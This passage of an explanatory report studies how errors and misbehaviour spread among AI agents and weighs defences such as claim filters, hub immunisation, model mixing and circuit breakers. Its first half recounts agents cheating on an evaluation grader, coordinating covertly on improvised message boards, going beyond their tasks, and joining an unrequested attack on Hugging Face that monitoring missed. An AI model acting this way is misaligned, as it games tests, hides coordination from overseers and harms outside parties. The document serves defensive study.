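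Much of this effort rested on a shared mistake. Within hours the agents had a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check. An agent could discover this only by submitting an answer, which ended its run, so the belief persisted and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check. They did better with claims they could test. For example, when one agent predicted a wave of system restarts, others pointed out that the restarts hadn't happened.

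### Was it contagion?

The board grew from one agent to 53 in three hours, but only to 76 in the next three. If each agent had kept bringing in others at the same rate, as in the early stage of an epidemic, the number would have reached about 2,800. The slowdown is what one would expect if a limited pool of agents was already searching in the same place and most of them found the board quickly. The later growth came largely with the agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

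The agents that joined also tended to be working on tasks that no model has ever solved. There are 198 such tasks among the 898, and OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task outside this group. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led them to the board. Anderson argues that this may also have made them easy to influence, since the board helped to justify what they were already doing.

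Agents also came up with the same ideas independently. The founder of the main board didn't know that another, less popular board had started about five hours earlier. OpenAI found that the research model had learned to use improvised channels during training, and that serious cases became more common as training went on, so erasing the messages on 6 July did not remove the habit. Anderson also cites a UK AI Security Institute report that instances of another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs.

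The arrival of agents at the board resembles what epidemiologists call a common-source outbreak, in which people fall ill from a shared source, such as a well. The comparison is imperfect because the agents wrote the messages on the board themselves, and more messages presumably made it easier to notice. But calculating a reproduction number for the board would require knowing how many agents would have started a board anyway.

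What agents did after they arrived is better evidence of influence. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% joined the attack, most within hours, although some only briefly. These agents make up at least 480 of the roughly 700 attackers, so the new launches can't explain most of the attack. Before the first success against Hugging Face, only about 20% of the agents on the board had been involved.

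An analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour lists why they did so. An agent could have several reasons.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| See what turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
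| Get the program in their task restarted | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

A language model assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. If they are correct, at most 46 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a wish to help. Nearly all of them wanted information for their own purposes. Most seem to have responded to news of an opportunity rather than to other agents taking it. This is still a cascade, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds did, but it is closer to a broadcast than to a chain of imitation.

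Some agents cited their peers. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The clearest sign of social influence is that some agents acted against their own interests. Recruiters asked agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and several agreed. One still had a very large budget left when others urged it to sacrifice its run. It decided that its chances were "maybe already near zero" and did so. A shared problem explains why agents would cheat, but not why one would give up its run for the others.

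Restraint could also spread through the board. One agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. Such cases were rare, and no agent tried to alert a person.

The most likely explanation combines both processes. Similar agents with the same unsolvable problem found the board largely independently, and the board then led most of them to join an attack that few would have attempted alone. Controlled experiments in which agents copied a teammate's cheat after it had been accepted make this second step more plausible, but they can't show how large its effect was here.

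### Warnings in the record

Since the agents were supposed to be isolated, the normal number of messages between them was zero. A monitor could therefore have treated a single message as a warning, without having to detect a subtle change in variance. The first request for help came almost 54 hours before any agent obtained internal data from Hugging Face. The number of agents posting passed 50 about three hours after that request, which would still have left two days to respond. The share of messages about Hugging Face would have been a much later signal, because it rose mainly after the first success, when only hours remained before the attack went deeper.

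Critical slowing down would probably have been no help, because the attack took off suddenly after one agent's discovery.

OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, so that it could measure what the models were capable of. It was also not running its system for monitoring agents' reasoning. The company says the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made this judgement in hindsight, after expanding the system with this kind of incident in mind.

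Security alerts did work, however. The one on 27 June led responders to agents that were using the software service as a message board, and another on 5 July led them to evidence that agents had taken control of the service. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time, so the failure in those weeks was more in how people responded to the alerts than in detection.

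Contact between agents would have been a good sign that isolation had broken down, but it would not have helped much in predicting when an attack would come. Boards had existed for almost eight weeks before OpenAI erased them on 6 July, and there was no attack on this scale in that time. An operator waiting for a more specific signal might therefore have ignored the contact.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appears calmer. It had more than two million registered agents when *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) described it. It is uncertain how much of its content the agents produced on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a news report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

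Two studies of AI-agent social networks found that hostility and negativity spread only to a limited extent. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that early hostile posts in a thread led to significantly more conflict in later replies, but the agents rarely escalated and tended to disengage. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) studied almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts drew many more replies than others, but most of those replies were neutral, and there was little evidence that negativity spread from one day to the next.

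These findings are compatible, because a hostile post can make hostile replies more common while most replies stay neutral. For example, if 15% of the replies to a hostile post are hostile, the reproduction number is 0.6 with four replies per post but 1.2 with eight. The extra attention that negative posts receive could have pushed the number above 1 even though most replies were neutral. But the site had only about one comment for every two posts, so few posts can have drawn enough replies for that. Both studies are also observational, and a provocative subject may attract hostile posts and hostile replies without either causing the other.

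The pattern of contact may also matter. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites work by Williams and Ferdinand, who found that nearly all active agents were connected within a day but seldom replied back to one another. Agents that mostly broadcast have little chance to quarrel back and forth. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, had a common goal and a reason to act on what they read.

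### What one incident can establish

A single incident can prove that something is possible. The July 2026 incident proved that a large group of agents can organise an attack that nobody asked for, which until then had only been predicted. Detailed records can also rule out particular explanations, as the timing of the fund's sales and the presence of 533 agents already on the board do.

The records are not enough to estimate how often such events will happen. If conditions stayed the same from the first note on 12 May to the end of the attack on 13 July, one major attack in those 62 days gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate of one attack every 11 days to one in almost seven years. Investigators also study the incidents that did serious damage, so the warning signs they find may also occur in cases that did not, just as signs found only in populations that collapsed may also occur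 in populations that survived. Testing a sign would require checking for it in the boards that led to no major attack and in the many sharp market falls that stopped by themselves.

Because the agents are AI, researchers could in principle repeat the incident with and without the message board. Wijk and colleagues couldn't, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and given no one access to it. For now, nobody knows how many of the 700 agents would have attacked Hugging Face if each had worked alone.

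## Interventions meant to stop or contain a cascade

In the earlier team of six buying agents that all read one another, the passing probability b is 0.1, the recovery rate d is 0.4 and the spectral radius ρ is 5. The ratio bρ/d is therefore 1.25, so errors grow. An operator could bring the ratio below 1 by cutting b below 0.08, raising d above 0.5, or rearranging the team so that ρ falls below 4. The operator could also pause the agents, or make them less alike so that fewer of them start with the same error.

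### Filtering what agents pass on

Xie and colleagues, who tracked an outdated notice through six software frameworks, also built a filter that checks every message before delivery. The filter splits the message into individual claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. The record stores who made a claim, when, and which other claims support or contradict it, so an operator can trace an error back to its source.

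The filter delivers any claim that follows from the record and adds it to the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter returns the whole message to the sender for rewriting, along with the evidence. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and delivers the rest of the message. Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The filter's light mode delivers these with a warning label, its balanced mode searches for evidence when they come from a hub, and its strict mode always searches for evidence.

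The researchers tested the filter on three frameworks by inserting one false claim, either stated plainly or disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. They compared the filter with agents that review their own messages, a guard that replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder, and a guard that blocks unexpected handovers between agents.

| Defence | Final answer free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable answer | Seconds per usable answer |
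|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Filter, light | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| Message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Handover guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

The two guards stopped the error mostly by halting the work. The filter did much better, but it used roughly three to eight times as many tokens as unprotected teams did in a related test, where they used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds.

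Its main result, no final infection in at least 89% of runs, is an average that includes the plain claims, most of which failed even without a defence. Against the disguised claims alone, the three modes averaged 86%, 90% and 93%. The results were weakest on LangGraph, where the light mode kept out the "company policy" claim in only 58% of runs and no mode kept out the false security fix in more than 77%. Without the filter, these claims reached nearly every LangGraph answer.

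The filter had to block false claims as well as detect them. When it detected them but let them through, only 3% of answers were clean, about the same as with no defence. Vaid's reviewer had a similar weakness because it left rejected cheats visible.

The filter seems to slow the spread of errors without bringing the team below the threshold. In LangGraph, the fitted value of b fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in light mode and 0.04 in strict mode, but the fitted d fell to zero, so bρ still exceeded d. At these values, a small seed grows by 12% a round in light mode and 7% in strict mode, compared with 65% without the filter. It takes six to ten rounds to double, rather than less than two. That is enough protection for a short task, but perhaps not for agents that work together for days. The fits come from short runs, so such small values are uncertain.

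The filter could also make an error permanent. If "$40" enters the record as confirmed, the filter will send back every message that gives the correct price of $14. The small language model that makes the first comparison wrongly accepted 2.3% of the claims that didn't follow from the record. That figure apparently comes from one error in 44 claims, so the true rate could be several times higher. The researchers built their own knowledge base for checking uncertain claims, and an operator without one would have to leave more of those claims unresolved.

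### Helping agents recover

Of the ways to raise the recovery rate, self-review takes the fewest resources, but it worked badly. When the false claim was disguised, between 1% and 19% of final answers were free of it, depending on the framework and the disguise. This is probably because an agent checks its message against a context that contains the same false claim. To recover, agents need evidence from outside the conversation, such as the invoice.

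An operator can also clear the shared record, which rids every agent of the existing errors at once if the agents keep no other memory. New errors can still spread as easily as before. At OpenAI, an agent started a new message board two days after the company erased the old ones.

More correction can make things worse. Later agents in the hallucination chains also removed true details, and buying agents that check entries only against one another can restore a wrong price.

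### Immunising hubs

Immunising an agent means making it unable to adopt an error or pass it on, for example by having it check every price against the invoice. Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with 25 workers who have no contact with one another. The spectral radius is √25, or 5, so errors grow at the same rates as before. Immunising the coordinator stops the spread completely, whereas bringing the ratio below 1 by immunising only workers would take ten of them. In the team of six, where everyone has five contacts, immunising any two agents is enough to bring the ratio below 1.

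The general results come from research on computer viruses and disease in the early 2000s. Let λ be b/d, and let ⟨k⟩ and ⟨k²⟩ be the averages of the agents' degrees and of their squared degrees. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, show that stopping an infection by immunising agents at random requires a share

g = 1 − ⟨k⟩ / (λ⟨k²⟩)

A few hubs make ⟨k²⟩ very large, which pushes g towards 1. In simulations with λ = 0.25 and a mean degree of six, a fairly even network needed about 38% of its nodes immunised, whether the researchers chose them at random or started with the best connected. A network with large hubs needed only about 16% when they immunised the hubs first. If nodes in such a network are chosen at random, their formulas give about 71% for 10,000 nodes and 81% for a million. On a map of 6,313 internet systems, immunising a random quarter reduced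 infection by less than half, while immunising a very small share of the best-connected systems nearly eliminated it.

Targeting hubs requires a map of who is connected to whom. A company can usually draw one from its own agents' message logs, but *Epidemic processes in complex networks* points out that such maps are often incomplete. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, by Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, describes a method that works without a map, which is to pick a node at random and immunise a randomly chosen contact of that node. Hubs have many contacts, so this method selects them often. In the example with 25 workers, the first attempt finds the coordinator 96% of the time, compared with 4% for a purely random choice. On networks with very large hubs, the method reduced the share of nodes that need immunising from nearly all to about 25%. The 25%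 figure is based on a stricter target than the 16% figure, because it requires stopping an infection however easily it passes from node to node.

The balanced mode of the message filter is a small test of this idea on AI agents. In LangGraph, checking uncertain claims from hubs raised the share of clean answers from 58% to 86% when the false claim looked like company policy, and checking all agents' claims did no better. In MetaGPT, the balanced mode kept out the same claim in 88% of runs, compared with 95% for the strict mode, but used less than half as many tokens.

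Protecting hubs is less useful under a threshold rule, because the rule already makes them hard to convert. It fails if an attacker controls the hubs from the start. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani note that networks built around hubs lose much of their ability to carry information when a few hubs are removed, so disconnecting a suspicious hub altogether is risky.

### Cutting links

Removing links lowers ρ, but those links also carry corrections and useful ideas. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) measured both effects on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Teams with a moderate number of links were the most accurate, since very dense teams spread too many errors and very sparse ones passed on too few good answers. The paper recommends many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, which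 requires the operator to know which agents are accurate.

According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), research on how to connect agents mainly aims to improve performance and efficiency, for example by pruning redundant links to save tokens. Under a threshold rule, such pruning can make a team less safe. In the earlier example from Watts's theory, cutting the mean degree from 5 to 2 would allow one agent to start a large cascade. Sparse networks were also often easier to tip in the naming game.

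### Mixing models

The evidence suggests that mixing models only partly reduces failures that all agents share. In the comparison that Reid and colleagues cite, two models that are both wrong give the same answer about 60% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time and give the same wrong answer 2.4% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, they give the same wrong answer 12% of the time. Two identical copies could do so up to 20% of the time. So even if two different models always fail on the same questions, the second model catches some errors that a copy would miss.

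The earlier experiments also suggest that using different models or providers helps in some cases. GPT-5.3 seemed to gain more from two drafts by other models than from one of its own, but in Kohli's simulated market, using different providers helped only against false news that reached just one of them.

Mixing models may help most when one of them resists a particular behaviour, because adding that model then works like immunising agents at random. Early on in Vaid's networks, each cheating agent led roughly two others to cheat, so replacing more than half of the agents with a model that never copies cheating would bring the reproduction number below 1. Such a model is hard to find because the ranking of models changed between experiments and even within one of them.

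A badly chosen mix of models can be worse than a uniform population. Adding an easily swayed model creates a place for a cascade to start, and in Watts's theory a wider spread of thresholds allows cascades on more kinds of network. Other models also persuaded Llama 70B more easily than copies of itself did.

### Pausing activity

A circuit breaker stops agents from interacting, but it may not remove the errors they already have. Suppose the six buying agents stop copying prices for three rounds but continue to check them. Each round of checking removes 40% of the wrong entries, so 22% remain after three rounds. Once copying resumes, the number of wrong entries grows by about 10% a round and returns to its previous level after about 16 rounds. If the pause also stops the checking, its only benefit is that it gives people time to find the cause.

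Stock markets provide the most evidence on whether pauses work, and it is mixed. The five-second halt during the 2010 flash crash came just before prices recovered. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* explains that, under rules US regulators revised in 2012, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. In March 2020, the 7% limit halted the market on four days, and the index did not fall 13% on any of them. The halts may have helped, but no one knows what would have happened without them.

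China's circuit breaker fared much worse. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the country's main index halted trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed after only 13 minutes of trading. The authorities suspended the rule that night, as Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reported. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator said the rule had done more harm than good but was not the main reason for the slump, and analysts said the limits were too low and too close together.

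One explanation is the *magnet effect*. Traders who fear that a halt will trap them sell first, and their selling pushes prices closer to the limit. In trading records from those two days, prices tended to fall further as they approached a limit, and the effect was stronger for the limit that closed the market for the day. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market, slowed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to volatility.

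It is hard to prove that the limit itself attracts prices, because prices near a limit are already moving fast. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes a similar problem with limits on single shares. Large investors bought heavily on days when a share reached its upper limit, which may have sped up the rise. But they may just have been trying to buy before smaller investors who chase any big price move.

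Pausing only part of a connected system can disrupt the rest, as happened in US markets on 24 August 2015. Fears about China's economy led to heavy selling at the opening, and safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off delayed the start of trading in many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, began to trade while nearly half of the shares they held had not yet opened there, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without current prices for those holdings, traders had little basis for valuing the funds, and fund prices plunged. The plunge triggered automatic pauses in individual funds, a safeguard that exchanges had introduced after the flash crash. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 products.

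Late openings can't fully explain the volatility, since a large fund that holds shares listed on Nasdaq, a different exchange, was also extremely volatile. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of offers to buy and sell. A fund's size and usual trading volume did not predict whether it would pause, although funds that normally moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to. An operator of AI agents might likewise find that an agent's record under normal conditions does little to predict whether it will trip a circuit breaker under stress.

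Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made matters worse that day by responding inconsistently. In the buying team, the equivalent mistake would be to pause the agents that check invoices while the others keep ordering.

### Proposals for economies of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes combining many of these measures. It argues that human-level general AI may first emerge from many cooperating agents rather than a single system. It recommends that such agents trade in a controlled market, with gates between that market and the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure.

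The market would have circuit breakers with several levels. If transactions rose suddenly, or one group captured computing resources, the breakers might first raise fees or slow access for the agents involved. In a serious case, they would pause all non-essential activity until someone had identified the problem. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit, so they want the limits to change and stay secret. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, because agents can't race towards a limit they don't know. But agents could discover limits by trial and error, and agents that expect a halt at any moment might rush to act even in calm conditions.

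Small taxes on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding one another with messages. The paper also suggests a fee for adding redundant material to a shared database, so an entry that is 95% redundant would be expensive. In the price record, this fee would discourage agents from repeatedly copying "$40", but it could also discourage a second agent from confirming that the invoice lists $14. The researchers acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable. A tax on every message has the same problem, since it makes both errors and corrections more expensive.

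*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same group, focuses on how easily trouble inside an agent economy can reach the human one. Agents could use their own currencies, with controls on exchanging them for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread. Separate currencies for separate purposes would add further barriers. Some route for contagion always remains, because a completely sealed economy would be useless. Automated overseers would watch for trouble, a second automated layer could temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and people would decide only the hardest cases. Overseers that run on the same model as the agents may miss the same errors the agents do, and a false alarm could freeze an agent that many others depend on.

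These measures need someone with the power to impose them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single company can pause all its agents, but nobody can pause every agent on the open internet. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that without deliberate design, the agent economy will emerge by accident with few barriers, because no single participant controls how open it is. Under central control, people or agents could take over the oversight system and disable it or use it as a weapon, a danger that *Distributional AGI Safety* calls capture.

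Both papers are proposals and report no experiments, and *Distributional AGI Safety* says that many of its measures still need to be developed. The nearest evidence comes from other studies, including Xie and colleagues' tests of message checks on real language-model agents. In Kohli's simulated market, a cap on agents' trading reduced the worst losses by about a third, but those agents followed fixed rules and couldn't learn to avoid the cap. The evidence on trading halts comes from markets where people and conventional programs trade.

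*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. Pilots could show how agents respond to a fee or a freeze. Small pilots would show less about cascades, because group size can change the outcome, as it did in the naming game.
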